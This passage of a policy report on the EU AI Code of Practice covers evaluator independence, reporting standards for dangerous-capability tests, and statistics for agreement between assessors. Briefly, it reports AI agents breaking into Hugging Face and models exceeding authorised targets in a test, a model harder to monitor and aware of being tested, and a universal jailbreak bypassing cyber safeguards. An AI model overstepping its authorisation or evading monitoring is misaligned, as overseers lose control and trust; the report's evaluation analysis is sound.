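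The second exception is reasonable in a field with few specialists, but a company could qualify for it after a half-hearted search, for example by advertising a difficult evaluation on unattractive terms and receiving no applications. The company must justify its use of the exception in the Model Report, so the AI Office could ask what it offered and whom it contacted.

"Independent external" means a person or organisation with "no financial, operational, or management dependence" on the provider or its subsidiaries and associates. The evaluator must also be free from the provider's control when reaching conclusions, with contractual safeguards and a conflict-of-interest policy. The definition does not set a numerical limit on financial dependence. An evaluator that earns 60% of its income from one provider is hard to call independent, but it is less clear whether one that earns 10% is.

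Control over publication also matters. METR's report on GPT-5 (2025) opens with a note that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the report, which METR says was not true of its other published reports. Readers cannot rule out that OpenAI changed a finding, though the note does not show that it did. The Code now says that when a Model Report includes evaluators' reports, the evaluators should keep control over publishing their findings, within existing duties of confidentiality.

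Providers may not store or analyse evaluators' test inputs or the model's outputs without the evaluators' express permission. Otherwise, a provider could learn the questions during one test and train its next model on them.

Evaluators also need help from the company, which can affect their independence in a subtler way. OpenAI gives them guidance on getting the best results from its models and asks them to run at least a baseline test through Codex, its coding assistant. This makes them less likely to underestimate a model. But if they relied only on the company's setup, they could miss what an attacker would build. When the UK's AISI tested GPT-5.5, it used Codex to create its own harness. Its testers found a universal jailbreak, a single method that bypassed the safeguards on all the malicious cyber requests OpenAI had supplied.

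### STREAM: a checklist for reports

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, propose a reporting standard for question-based tests of chemical and biological capabilities. They consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. The checklist has six parts:

- **Threat relevance:** which danger the test concerns, what result would establish or rule out a worrying capability, and a sample question with its answer.
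- **Construction and scoring:** the number and type of questions, who or what graded the answers, and how well graders agreed.
- **Elicitation:** the exact model version, the safeguards active during the test and the techniques used to bring out the model's abilities.
- **Model performance:** typical and best scores, their uncertainty, the number of runs and results under other conditions.
- **Baseline:** how people did on the test and how the researchers recruited them, or why a human comparison would not make sense.
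- **Interpretation:** what the company concludes, what evidence would prove it wrong, what it expects of future models, how long it had to study the results before release, and any notable disagreements about them.

Leaving one detail of a test out of a report can mislead readers. For its o3 model, OpenAI changed a published test of laboratory protocols from multiple-choice to open questions, to make it harder and more realistic. A model that can answer 40% of the questions in such a test without seeing any options, and guesses the rest, would score about 55% on a multiple-choice version with four options per question, but only 40% on the open version. A reader who did not know about the change might conclude that the newer model was less capable than an older one.

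McCaslin and colleagues cite earlier reviews which found that model reports often leave out basic details of method. They explain how outsiders can use STREAM to score a report, but their example is stylised and does not show how real companies compare. A high score would show only that a company had described its test well, so a report on a test with ten badly chosen questions could still get full marks.

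### What companies and outsiders report

Real reports have been scored in a different area, the social impacts of AI. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) examined 186 reports that developers published when they released a model, and 248 later sources, 211 of them entirely from third parties. The study covered seven topics: bias, sensitive content, unequal performance between groups, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data or moderate content.

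An annotator scored each report from 0 to 3 on each topic. A report got 0 if it didn't mention the topic, 1 for a vague statement, 2 for a concrete result with little explanation, and 3 for a result with enough detail to understand it in context. A second annotator independently scored a subset of 390 items. The team also interviewed ten representatives of model developers.

Developers' own reports averaged 0.77, and third-party evaluations averaged 2.64. Part of this gap comes from the study's design. A developer's report gets a 0 for every topic it leaves out, so a company that gets a perfect score on bias but says nothing about the other six topics averages 0.43. The team searched for third-party studies by topic and kept only peer-reviewed papers and public leaderboards, so a paper on bias is unlikely to score 0 on bias. The comparison therefore shows that third parties explain their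 chosen topics well, but not that they would cover all seven for any particular model.

The decline in companies' own reporting is harder to dismiss. The average for environmental costs fell from 2.25 for the four models released in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 for the eleven released in the third quarter of 2025. Reuel and colleagues also found declines within single companies, so differences in which companies released models each quarter are unlikely to be the whole explanation. Meta, for example, reported on bias in detail for its early models but only vaguely for its latest. Across all companies, the trend for bias is less steady, and the quarterly average rose from 0.32 to 1.09 between the last two quarters in the data.

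Third parties cannot supply all the information that developers leave out. Only about 15 of the 186 release reports contained any information on data and moderation work. Third parties rarely covered it either, because only the developer knows whom it employed and on what terms. One interviewee said that evaluations tend to happen when they help to sell the product or "if regulation forces us".

The study does not cover chemical weapons, cyber offence or loss of control, and it deliberately excludes reports by organisations such as METR, AISI and Apollo because they deal with other risks. It scored how fully developers and outsiders reported their tests, but did not assess the quality of those tests. For the Code, the study is mainly relevant to fundamental rights and other harms beyond the four specified risks, where a provider has the most freedom to decide that it has nothing to report.

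### Whose word supports the claims of 2026

The claims in OpenAI's publications on GPT-6 Astra have very different support. ARC Prize ran the ARC-AGI-3 tests itself and published the costs and conditions, so that result does not rely on OpenAI's own reporting. In its safety overview, OpenAI itself concluded that Astra resists jailbreaks much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, based on its own offline tests and on jailbreak testing by both staff and outsiders.

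The claim that Astra stays within its instructions comes from a test that OpenAI designed after its agents broke into Hugging Face. The test gives a model a difficult or impossible task and records whether it goes beyond its authorised target. According to OpenAI's launch announcement, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases "without production safeguards" and Astra in 0%. It is unclear from this wording whether Astra also ran without safeguards, which is the kind of detail that should be reported under STREAM. How much the 0% shows also depends on the number of cases. With no failures in 20 cases, the true rate could still be as high as 14% at 95% confidence, while with none in 300 it would be at most about 1%.

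Other statements are more credible because they describe weaknesses that the company has little reason to invent. In the system card for Astra, OpenAI acknowledges that the model is harder to monitor than its predecessor and that the model's awareness of being tested limits the alignment tests. Outsiders would still need access to measure how large these weaknesses are.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, published in July 2026, has a section on external testing and also reports record results on "several third-party benchmarks". Such results may be only partly outside evidence, because outsiders wrote the questions but the developer may have run the test and chosen the harness. Others can check a result of this kind more easily than one from a private test, but until someone reruns it, it still depends on the developer.

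Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes one model released in two forms with different levels of safeguards. Fable 5.1 is for general use, and its additional safeguards prevent it from doing certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Any customer can check whether Fable 5.1 refuses a particular request, but measuring how much danger the safeguards remove requires access to both forms, because a refusal reduces danger only if the model could otherwise have done the task.

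Both companies' claims about general ability are therefore easier to verify than their claims about safeguards, even though the safeguards matter more to the decision to release. Safeguards can also change late in the process. After AISI found the universal jailbreak in GPT-5.5, OpenAI said its own testing confirmed that it had fixed the problem. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that AISI could not properly test the final configuration, so the public had only OpenAI's assurance. If safeguards change after an outside test, the report should include the change and the evaluator should get time to retest them.

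### Sharing dangerous test material

Publishing a whole test lets anyone look for faults in it, as OpenAI's engineers did with SWE-bench Verified. But the answers can then leak into training data, and questions about weapons or cyber-attacks may help an attacker. The hospital company, for example, could not safely publish 50 working exploits to prove that its scores were right.

However, the company could safely publish much of what readers need, including the number of tasks, the success rate, the harness, the budget, the scoring rule and the number of refusals, because none of these describes a flaw. Only the tasks, the answers and some elicitation techniques need protection, so security does not justify withholding the sample size.

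When details are too sensitive to publish, McCaslin and colleagues recommend that developers give them to an independent third party, such as a government AI institute, and include a statement from it in the published report. This is a sensible compromise, but its value depends on what the third party did. A statement that it reran the test and obtained 14 successes in 50 tasks is much stronger than a statement that it read the questions.

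*GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (Paskov, Berglund and colleagues, 2024) suggests ways to protect a company's secrets during such checks. Outsiders could study a model in depth through a controlled interface without receiving a copy of it, or work in a secure room on the company's premises, under contracts that make them liable for leaks. A secure room allows the deepest access but gives the company control over the building, the equipment and the timetable. For a test of cyber skills, a controlled interface would often be enough.

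### The proposed taskforce

The same RAND working paper, written before the Code existed, proposed a permanent EU body of independent researchers to set standards for evaluations. It called for tests to have the three qualities that now make up rigour in the Code and to be portable, so that different organisations could run them on their own equipment without much extra work. The body would update its standards regularly, for example every year. It would also approve and review outside evaluators, and audit the methods and results of providers, evaluators and the AI Office.

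Paskov and colleagues suggested two bodies created by the AI Act that could host the taskforce. The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts already has the task of helping to develop evaluation methods, and its members must be independent of industry. The Advisory Forum includes a European standards organisation and would allow companies to take part. Paskov and colleagues also warned that the taskforce might struggle to match industry salaries, become too slow for the field, deter new evaluators with paperwork, or create a false impression that the risks were under control.

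The Code's wording on reproducibility is very close to the paper's. This does not prove that the paper influenced the Code, since the paper cites earlier work for the definition. The Code does not list portability as a separate requirement, though it mentions shared tools and technical standards as evidence of reproducibility. It does not set up a taskforce. Providers select their own outside evaluators and explain their choice in the Model Report, and the AI Office can question that choice.

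Vetting evaluators is the part of the proposal most worth reviving. Each provider now judges whether an evaluator is qualified and independent, and it has a commercial interest in the answer. A public list of approved evaluators would reduce that conflict of interest. It would also make the second exception harder to abuse, because a provider that claimed to have found no suitable evaluator would have to explain why it had not hired one from the list.

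## Measuring agreement between assessors

Two evaluators from an approved list could read the same test results and still put the same risk in different classes. The provider's choice of evaluator could then affect the risk's class and perhaps the decision to release the model. In *Measuring agreement among several raters*, Moons and Vandervieren (2025) say that ratings should ideally vary only because the things being rated differ.

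Two assessors can agree and both be wrong, for example if they learned the job at the same company and share a blind spot. Disagreement is more informative, because when two assessors answer a yes-or-no question differently, one of them is wrong, unless the question is so vague that both answers are defensible. If the questions are clear, eight disagreements in 100 cases mean at least eight errors.

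### Where assessors choose a class

In the hospital case, people sort things into classes at several points. During testing, someone labels each of the model's outputs, for instance as a working exploit, a failed one or a refusal. The company may then rate severity in words or bands. Next, it decides which risk tier the model has reached. This requires adding a safety margin as well as comparing two numbers, so two careful people could put a score of 30% on different sides of a 40% threshold.

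After release, staff also classify incidents. Under Measure 9.3 of the Code, the type of a serious incident determines how soon the provider must report it after learning that its model was involved. The deadline is two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death. Serious harm to health, property or the environment must be reported within fifteen days, as must a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights. Suppose a gang uses the model to lock a hospital's records, and the hospital recovers most of them within a week. One assessor may call this an irreversible disruption because some records are gone, which would give the provider two days to report it, while another calls it a cybersecurity breach, which would give the provider five.

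A team can check whether other people would assign the same classes as it did. Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Mandate*, catalogued 48 security threats to a Google protocol that lets AI agents pay for a user's shopping. They used a scoring system to derive a severity band for each threat, then asked eight raters to judge severity independently. A provider could check the ratings of its risk scenarios in the same way before relying on them.

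### What the Code asks for

The Code's glossary mentions agreement between annotators among the signs of internal validity. In the Future of Life Institute's edition, one of the listed examples is avoiding labelling bias in model evaluations, particularly those with human annotators, for instance "through blinding or reporting inter-annotator agreement". A provider could therefore reasonably claim to have followed the suggestion by hiding from its graders which model wrote each answer, without reporting agreement.

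The Code does not specify a coefficient or a threshold, and it applies the suggestion only to model evaluations, not to severity ratings, tiers or incident types. This limit is odd because labels on test outputs are often the easiest to agree on. Assessors can usually check whether an exploit runs, for example, but they may interpret a rating of "critical" differently.

### Two assessors and 100 scenarios

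The simplest measure is **raw agreement**, the share of items on which two assessors agree. Its weakness is that assessors can agree by chance. If two assessors each label 94% of scenarios harmless at random, they will agree on about 89% of the scenarios.

**Cohen's kappa** corrects for this. If *A* is the raw agreement and *E* is the agreement expected by chance,

κ = (*A* − *E*) ÷ (1 − *E*)

The analyst calculates *E* by multiplying, for each class, the share of items the first assessor puts in it by the share the second puts in it, and then adding up the products. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement equal to chance, and negative for agreement worse than chance.

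**Gwet's AC1**, which the statistician Kilem Gwet proposed in 2001, has the same form but a different *E*. Gwet reasoned that assessors agree by luck only on items where they guess, and that they guess less often when nearly everything falls into one class. *E* is the sum of *p*(1 − *p*) over all classes, divided by *q* − 1, where *q* is the number of classes and *p* is the average share of items that the assessors put in a given class. For two classes this is 2*p*(1 − *p*), which cannot exceed 0.5.

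Suppose two assessors at the hospital company sort 100 scenarios as above or below a severity threshold. The table shows two possible results.

| | Severe scenarios rare | Severe scenarios common |
|---|---|---|
| Both say below | 90 | 46 |
| Both say above | 2 | 46 |
| Only the first says above | 4 | 4 |
| Only the second says above | 4 | 4 |
| Raw agreement | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.29 | 0.84 |
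| Gwet's AC1 | 0.91 | 0.84 |

When severe scenarios are rare, each assessor puts 6% of the scenarios above the threshold. For kappa, *E* is 0.06 × 0.06 + 0.94 × 0.94, or 0.887, so kappa is (0.92 − 0.887) ÷ (1 − 0.887), or 0.29. For AC1, *E* is 2 × 0.06 × 0.94, or 0.113, so AC1 is 0.91. When severe scenarios are common, *E* is 0.5 for both coefficients, and both are 0.84.

The assessors disagree on eight scenarios in each column. Under kappa's assumptions, chance alone would produce about 11 disagreements when severe scenarios are rare and 50 when they are common. Eight disagreements are therefore a much larger share of the number expected by chance when severe scenarios are rare.

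This matters for systemic risk because severe cases are normally rare. Most scenarios are not catastrophes, and most outputs of a tested model are harmless, so high raw agreement comes mainly from easy cases. In the first column, the assessors agreed on only two of the ten scenarios that at least one of them put above the threshold. In the second column, they agreed on 46 of 54.

### More assessors, missing ratings and overlapping classes

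**Fleiss' kappa** extends Cohen's kappa to any fixed number of ratings per item, and different people may rate different items. Raw agreement becomes the share of pairs of raters who agree, averaged over the items. If *r* people rate an item and *n* of them choose a given class, the share for that item is the sum of *n*(*n* − 1) over all classes, divided by *r*(*r* − 1). When two of three assessors say "above" and the third says "below", one pair in three agrees. *E* is the sum of the squared shares of all ratings that fall into each class, and the rest of the formula is unchanged.

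**Krippendorff's alpha** allows for missing ratings. Its formula counts disagreement instead of agreement:

α = 1 − *D*ₒ ÷ *D*ₑ

*D*ₒ is the observed disagreement and *D*ₑ is the disagreement expected if all the ratings were shuffled among the items. For unordered classes, *D*ₑ is the chance that two ratings drawn at random without replacement differ. An item with three ratings counts for more than an item with two, and an item with only one is left out because there is no second rating to compare it with. A company can therefore use alpha when not every specialist has time to rate every item. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to these measures, equates alpha with Cohen's kappa for two raters and unordered classes. The two are only approximately equal, and only if both raters use each class at similar rates. In the example they do, and alpha is also 0.29.

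All these measures require each item to belong to exactly one class, but an attack on a hospital can be a cybersecurity breach and also cause a death. Moons and Vandervieren offer a version of Fleiss' kappa for such cases. They treat each class as a separate yes-or-no question, add up *A* − *E* across the classes, and divide by the sum of 1 − *E*. Suppose *A* and *E* are 0.90 and 0.50 for "cybersecurity breach" and 0.96 and 0.90 for "death". The separate kappas are 0.80 and 0.60, and the combined kappa is (0.40 + 0.06) ÷ (0.50 + 0.10), or 0.77. The combined kappa is closer to the kappa for the more common class, so a company should report the separate kappas too. The method also lets the analyst give more weight to more important classes.

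### A study with 96% agreement

Raw agreement between raters can be nearly perfect while alpha is close to zero. This happened for four of the 13 behaviours that people rated in *Multi-Turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues, 2025). The study covered 14 ways in which chatbots talk as if they were human, such as claiming to have had a childhood. These behaviours are relevant to harmful manipulation because users who see a chatbot as human may be easier to influence. To check the study's automated labels, 37 professional raters judged whether a behaviour was present or absent in 924 turns of dialogue, with three raters per turn.

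| Behaviour | Krippendorff's alpha | Average agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit reference to a human–AI relationship | 0.101 | 95.57% |
| Claims of physical movement | 0.545 | 84.41% |
| Claims of a personal history | 0.616 | 87.45% |
| Empathy | 0.111 | 55.57% |

The first and last rows have almost the same alpha for quite different reasons. If the percentages are shares of agreeing pairs, the raters must have said "yes" in only about 2.5% of their judgements on references to a relationship, even though the sample deliberately included extra examples of rare behaviours. For empathy, they would have said "yes" about half the time. AC1 would then be about 0.95 for references to a relationship and 0.11 for empathy.

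Ibrahim and colleagues correctly explain that alpha can be low despite high agreement when a behaviour is rare, but the low value still reflects a real problem. By the same arithmetic, when one rater reported a reference to a relationship, a second rater confirmed it only about one time in eight. The high agreement came mainly from the many messages that raters agreed contained no such reference. Rarity does not explain the low alpha for empathy, where the raters disagreed.

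### Which coefficient to trust

Defenders of AC1 object that kappa can make competent assessors look incompetent. Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017) make this case in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, using three evaluators' judgements of the quality of 57 randomised trials. In *A comparison of Cohen’s Kappa and Gwet’s AC1*, which Gwet co-wrote, pairs of clinicians agreed on 88% to 100% of diagnoses of schizoid personality disorder, but one pair had a kappa of only 0.565 and an AC1 of 0.757. In simulations cited in *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026), AC1 also tended to vary less from one small sample to the next.

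The main objection to AC1 is that it can be high when one assessor has done no work. Suppose the first assessor puts 6 of 100 scenarios above the threshold and the second marks all 100 "below" without reading them. Raw agreement and AC1 are both 0.94, higher than in the example with two serious assessors, while kappa is zero. Something similar happened in *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), which collects AI harms from social media comments. Two annotators checked samples of the automated results, and kappa fell to 0.000 in subsets where one of them chose the same class every time. The paper treats the zero as an artefact of skewed data and relies on the high AC1. The annotator may well have been right each time, but neither coefficient can show whether identical answers were correct or careless.

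*Multi-Label Agreement* explains that more data will not settle the dispute between kappa and AC1, because "chance" agreement is not something anyone observes. It is derived from a model of how people would assign classes without any information, and kappa and AC1 use different models. The same paper cites Vach and Gerke (2023), who argue that replacing kappa with AC1 therefore answers a different question rather than correcting the answer to the original one.

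Both coefficients also depend on how common the severe class is. Two assessors might each recognise 80% of truly severe scenarios and wrongly flag 3% of the others, with independent errors. If 5% of the scenarios are severe, their kappa will be about 0.44 and their AC1 about 0.92. If half are severe, kappa rises to 0.61 and AC1 falls to 0.63. The assessors are equally accurate in both cases, so neither coefficient measures their performance independently of the scenarios they rated.

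For rare severe risks, kappa is the safer of the two to look at first, because it is hard for assessors to get a high value without agreeing on the severe cases. But the best thing to publish is the table of counts, which contains four numbers when there are two assessors and two classes. Readers can use it to calculate any coefficient, as well as agreement on the severe class alone, which is twice the number of scenarios that both assessors put above the threshold, divided by the total number of "above" ratings. In the example this is 4 ÷ 12, or 0.33, compared with 0.96 for the "below" class.

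If a full table would be too large, it is better to report several measures than one. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports alpha, raw agreement, and kappa for each pair of judges, because safety labels are often imbalanced.

### Ordered classes and numerical scores

So far every disagreement has counted equally. On a severity scale of minor, moderate, major and catastrophic, confusing the first level with the last is worse than confusing neighbours. **Weighted kappa** gives each disagreement a penalty, and equals 1 minus the average observed penalty divided by the average penalty expected by chance. With the common quadratic weights, the penalty is the squared distance between the two levels, divided by the square of the largest possible distance. *PrivDev* (2026), a study of software that handles personal data, writes the same rule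 as a credit for near-agreement. On four levels the penalties are:

- one level apart: (1/3)² = 1/9;
- two levels apart: (2/3)² = 4/9;
- three levels apart: (3/3)² = 1.

Suppose two assessors each put 25 of 100 scenarios at each of four levels and disagree on 20. Ordinary kappa is 0.73 however far apart their ratings are. Weighted kappa is 0.92 if all 20 disagreements are one level apart, and 0.28 if in all 20 one assessor chose "minor" and the other "catastrophic".

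These weights give every one-level disagreement the same penalty of 1/9, which may not suit the decision. If the company restricts its model only for "major" and "catastrophic" risks, a disagreement between "moderate" and "major" affects whether it restricts the model, but one between "minor" and "moderate" does not. The company should therefore also merge the levels on each side of the boundary and measure agreement on whether a risk calls for restrictions.

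As with rare classes, alpha can be low despite close agreement when nearly all items get similar ordered ratings, because there is little real variation between items for annotators to agree about. In *Multilingual, Multimodal Pipeline for Creating Authentic and Structured Fact-Checked Claim Dataset* (2026), two annotators rated the coherence of AI-written justifications. Their scores were within one point of each other in 92% of cases, yet alpha was −0.043. AC2, a weighted form of AC1, ranged from 0.653 to 0.877 across the six qualities they rated.

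For numerical scores, such as severity from 0 to 100, analysts use the **intraclass correlation** (ICC). It is the share of all variation in the scores that comes from real differences between items. In its simplest form, with *k* ratings per item,

ICC = (*B* − *W*) ÷ (*B* + (*k* − 1)*W*)

where *B* is the mean square between items and *W* the mean square within items, two standard measures of variation.

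James lists six variants of the ICC, and the choice between them can change the result a lot. Suppose one assessor scores three scenarios 10, 20 and 30, and another scores them 20, 30 and 40. A variant that measures consistency gives 1, because the assessors rank and space the scenarios identically. A variant that measures absolute agreement gives 0.67. If the company acts on scores above 35, only the second assessor's scores would lead it to act, so it needs the variant that measures absolute agreement.

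Other variants measure the reliability of an average. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026), which analyses grades for AI-written answers, alpha was 0.571 for a single annotator's grade, but the ICC for the average of a panel was 0.802. Both figures are correct, but a provider that will rely on one assessor should not quote the figure for a panel.

| Measure | Assessors | Kind of rating | Missing ratings |
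|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | two, or pairs among many | classes | compare the pairs that exist |
| Cohen's kappa | two | unordered classes | leave out incomplete items |
| Weighted kappa | two | ordered classes | leave out incomplete items |
| Fleiss' kappa | two or more | unordered classes | needs equal numbers of ratings per item |
| Krippendorff's alpha | two or more | classes, ordered classes or numbers | allowed |
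| Gwet's AC1 and AC2 | two or more | AC1 unordered, AC2 ordered | allowed in extended versions |
| Intraclass correlation | two or more | numbers | basic formula needs equal numbers of ratings |

### Labels and cut-offs

Landis and Koch proposed the best-known scale for interpreting kappa in 1977. As *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* recounts, they called values of zero or less "poor", values up to 0.20 "slight", up to 0.40 "fair", up to 0.60 "moderate", up to 0.80 "substantial" and anything higher "almost perfect". They acknowledged that the divisions were arbitrary but thought them useful.

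Klaus Krippendorff is stricter and advises researchers to rely on data with an alpha of at least 0.80, draw only tentative conclusions between 0.67 and 0.80, and discard anything lower. He would therefore discard data with an alpha of 0.65, a value that counts as "substantial" on the other scale. Ibrahim and colleagues describe the thirteen alphas in their study as ranging from poor to moderate, but all are below 0.67.

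Both sets of cut-offs are arbitrary, and a fixed cut-off is also stricter for some data than for others. To reach a kappa of 0.80 when classes are evenly split, two assessors can disagree on at most 10 scenarios in 100. When each places only 6% of scenarios above the threshold, they can disagree on at most 2. Applying one coefficient's labels to another is even worse. In the example, the same ratings would be "fair" by kappa and "almost perfect" by AC1. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns against using Landis and Koch's labels for AC1, but *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1* uses them this way for the psychiatric diagnoses.

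A provider could set its own standard for agreement by asking how often a second assessor would change the decision. In the first column of the example, the first assessor put six scenarios above the threshold, and the second would have put four of them below it. If a scenario above the threshold gets months of further work and one below gets none, that is too much disagreement, whatever label the level of agreement is given.

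### How to run an agreement study

**Definitions should come first.** "Critical" should be defined as something an assessor can check, such as an outage of more than 48 hours at three or more hospitals. Borderline examples help. Ibrahim and colleagues told raters that a chatbot which says it loves walking with its father implies that it can walk and has a father, while one that calls the user's walk a good idea implies neither. Even with such guidance, their raters barely agreed on empathy, so a definition needs testing even if it looks clear to its author.

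The assessors train on a few practice scenarios, separate from those used to measure agreement. They rate them, compare answers and ask questions. If this leads to new wording, the team tests it on fresh scenarios, because agreement on the scenarios used to settle the rules would overstate how consistently assessors apply them.

Each assessor should work alone from the same evidence, without seeing the other ratings or knowing which class would delay a release. At least some should come from outside the team that wrote the definitions. Agreement between two colleagues doesn't show that any qualified assessor would reach the same class, so to test that, the company needs several assessors from different organisations. Assessors who contradict their own earlier ratings are unlikely to match anyone else's, so the company can also ask them to rate some items again weeks later, as *Intra and Inter-Rater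 Variability in the Interpretation of White Blood Cell Scintigraphy* did with three doctors reading scans of artificial hips and knees.

**The sample needs enough severe cases.** Under its assumptions, the doctors' study needed 59 scans to have a 90% chance of showing that kappa was above 0.50. If 6% of a company's scenarios are severe, a sample of 59 would contain only three or four of them. The company should add more severe scenarios and report how many it added, since the share of severe scenarios affects every coefficient.

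**Kappa should be reported with a confidence interval.** By the usual large-sample formula, the kappa of 0.29 has a 95% interval from about −0.07 to 0.65, which is compatible with anything from no agreement beyond chance to fairly good agreement. The kappa of 0.84, from the same number of scenarios, has an interval from 0.73 to 0.95. To narrow the interval to 0.1 on either side, the company would need about 110 scenarios in the evenly split case, where kappa was 0.84, and about 1,280 in the other. If one assessor had changed a single rating, putting below the threshold one of the two scenarios that both had put above it, kappa would have fallen from 0.29 to 0.13.

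Agreement should be calculated before anyone discusses the results, because it is always 100% after a discussion that ends in consensus. *Move Fast and Mend Things* reports agreement from before its annotators settled their differences.

The discussion is still useful because it shows why the assessors differed. One may have missed a page of evidence, or two may have read a definition differently, and the team can correct both. Other disagreements will remain. James points out that some differences between annotators are legitimate and that merging their answers can hide them. Two experts may agree on every fact about a hospital outage and still differ on whether a week of cancelled operations is "major". Before the study, the company should decide how to classify a scenario if its assessors still place it on different sides of a tier boundary. The cautious rule is to use the higher class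 until new evidence resolves the question.

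## What studies of agreement have found

The studies closest to the Code's task had people or language models rate security threats, security controls, chatbot answers and reports of AI incidents. None of them had independent assessors decide which of a provider's risk tiers a model had reached, so they are only indirect evidence of how well assessors would agree on a tier. Agreement ranged from nearly complete to no better than chance. It tended to be high when raters could check facts or apply a formula, and low when they had to decide what a good answer looks like.

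### Severity bands from a formula

Aviv and colleagues chose 25 of their 48 threats to Google's payment protocol, including some near the boundary of the "High" band. They recruited eight raters, half from academia and half from industry. All eight rated five of the threats, and four raters rated each of the other 20, for a total of 120 ratings. The raters worked alone after two practice examples.

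For each threat, the raters filled in 21 items, 11 of them from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a widely used scale for the severity of software flaws. The researchers then calculated a score and a severity band from the answers, so the raters did not choose the band themselves. Two raters' answers for the same threat gave the same band 92% of the time, and 111 of the 120 ratings matched the band from the study's original rater. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.80, with a 95% interval from 0.52 to 0.98, and Gwet's AC2 was 0.98.

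The interval for alpha is wide because there were only 25 threats, and the gap between alpha and AC2 suggests that most of the threats fell into the same band. Aviv and colleagues had decided beforehand to count the study as a success if the lower end of the interval for AC2 exceeded 0.61. The study met this test but would have failed it if they had used alpha instead.

Converting scores into bands also hides some disagreement. If a band covers scores from 4.0 to 6.9, two raters whose answers produce 4.2 and 6.7 count as agreeing completely. This may not matter if only the band determines what happens next, but it does matter if a company uses the scores to rank threats.

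Other research suggests that using CVSS does not by itself make ratings consistent. Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues surveyed 196 CVSS users for *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (2024) and found that they applied some metrics inconsistently, even to common types of flaw. In a follow-up with 59 participants, 68% gave the same flaws a different severity rating from before. Aviv and colleagues told their raters which system design to assume for each threat, which may explain part of the difference between the studies' results. A provider that derives severity from CVSS should therefore test its own assessors' consistency before relying on the formula.

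### Scores for security controls

In *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026), Huang, Halak and Kang report a smaller exercise in which two assessors independently scored 15 security controls, such as access limits and vulnerability scanning, in two open-source AI projects. Scores ranged from 0 (missing) to 3 (strong). The assessors gave the same score in 18 of 30 cases (60%) and were within one level of each other in 29.

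For the 30 pairs of scores, Cohen's kappa was 0.41 without weights, 0.58 with linear weights and 0.73 with quadratic weights. Linear weights make the penalty for a disagreement proportional to the number of levels between the two scores. On Landis and Koch's scale, agreement was "moderate" without weights or with linear weights, and "substantial" with quadratic weights.

Counting only the disagreements that would change a decision is more useful. If a company treats a control as adequate from level 2 upwards, the two assessors' published scores would lead to different decisions in 5 of the 30 cases, and kappa for that yes-or-no question would be 0.63. The other seven disagreements would not affect the decision.

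Huang and colleagues found that disagreements clustered where a project's documents described a control but no file showed that it was in place. The largest gap was on vulnerability scanning, which one assessor scored 0 and the other 2. A project's documents can describe such scans even though nothing in its software enforces them. Neither assessor was consistently stricter: one gave the higher score in five cases and the other in seven. This pattern is better explained by unclear evidence than by assessors applying different standards, and a more precise definition would probably resolve much of the disagreement.

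The team expects differences between assessors to have little effect on its final results, because nearly all the differences are of only one level. This is plausible but not certain, because the team's method rates some protections by the weakest of several required controls, and a one-level change in that control's score can directly change the result. Recalculating the results with the second assessor's scores would show how much the differences matter.

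### Three psychiatrists

Agreement was far lower in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), by Jafari, Rust and colleagues. Three psychiatrists rated 360 answers from four AI models to invented messages about mental health. They scored each answer from 1 to 5 on eight factors, including the severity and likelihood of harm, empathy, and whether the answer made an AI's limits clear. Before rating the answers, they spent 90 minutes going through the scales together and practising.

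The intraclass correlation for a single rater ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 across the eight factors. Krippendorff's alpha was −0.001 for severity of harm, −0.014 for likelihood, and −0.20 for clarity about an AI's limits, where the interval was entirely below zero. Averaging the three ratings raised the intraclass correlation only a little, and it stayed below 0.60 for every factor.

The three psychiatrists differed systematically in how leniently they scored. Their average scores across all factors were 4.19, 3.76 and 3.64. The most lenient psychiatrist scored higher than the strictest in 52% of comparisons and lower in 15%.

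The strictest rater gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2 for clarity about an AI's limits. In an interview, this psychiatrist explained that they had given high scores only to answers that reminded users they were talking to an AI and not to a professional. The most lenient rater was satisfied if an answer did not claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. The strictest rater gave a 2 to 96% of the answers that the most lenient rater gave a 4.

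Jafari and colleagues conclude that the experts held three coherent but incompatible views of good care, which prioritised safety, engagement with the patient and cultural context respectively. The researchers also report that disagreement was greatest on answers about suicide and self-harm, a stronger claim than their figures support. The ratings of an answer deviated from their average by 0.60 points on a five-point scale for suicidal thoughts and 0.46 for attention deficit disorder, a statistically significant but small difference. The figure for answers that might reinforce hallucinations was marginally higher than the one for suicidal thoughts.

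The near-zero alpha for severity is also harder to interpret because the strictest psychiatrist's severity scores averaged 4.73 out of 5, and such bunching can lower alpha. The paper first defines 5 as the best score on every factor, but later treats a high severity score as a sign of more harm. This inconsistency doesn't affect the coefficients, but the claim that this psychiatrist judged the answers both more harmful and less helpful holds only under the later reading.

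The psychiatrists' scores for probability and severity correlated at 0.91, so the psychiatrists barely distinguished between the two. If an analyst estimates risk by multiplying both figures from the same expert, the result may largely count one overall impression twice.

### Language models as judges

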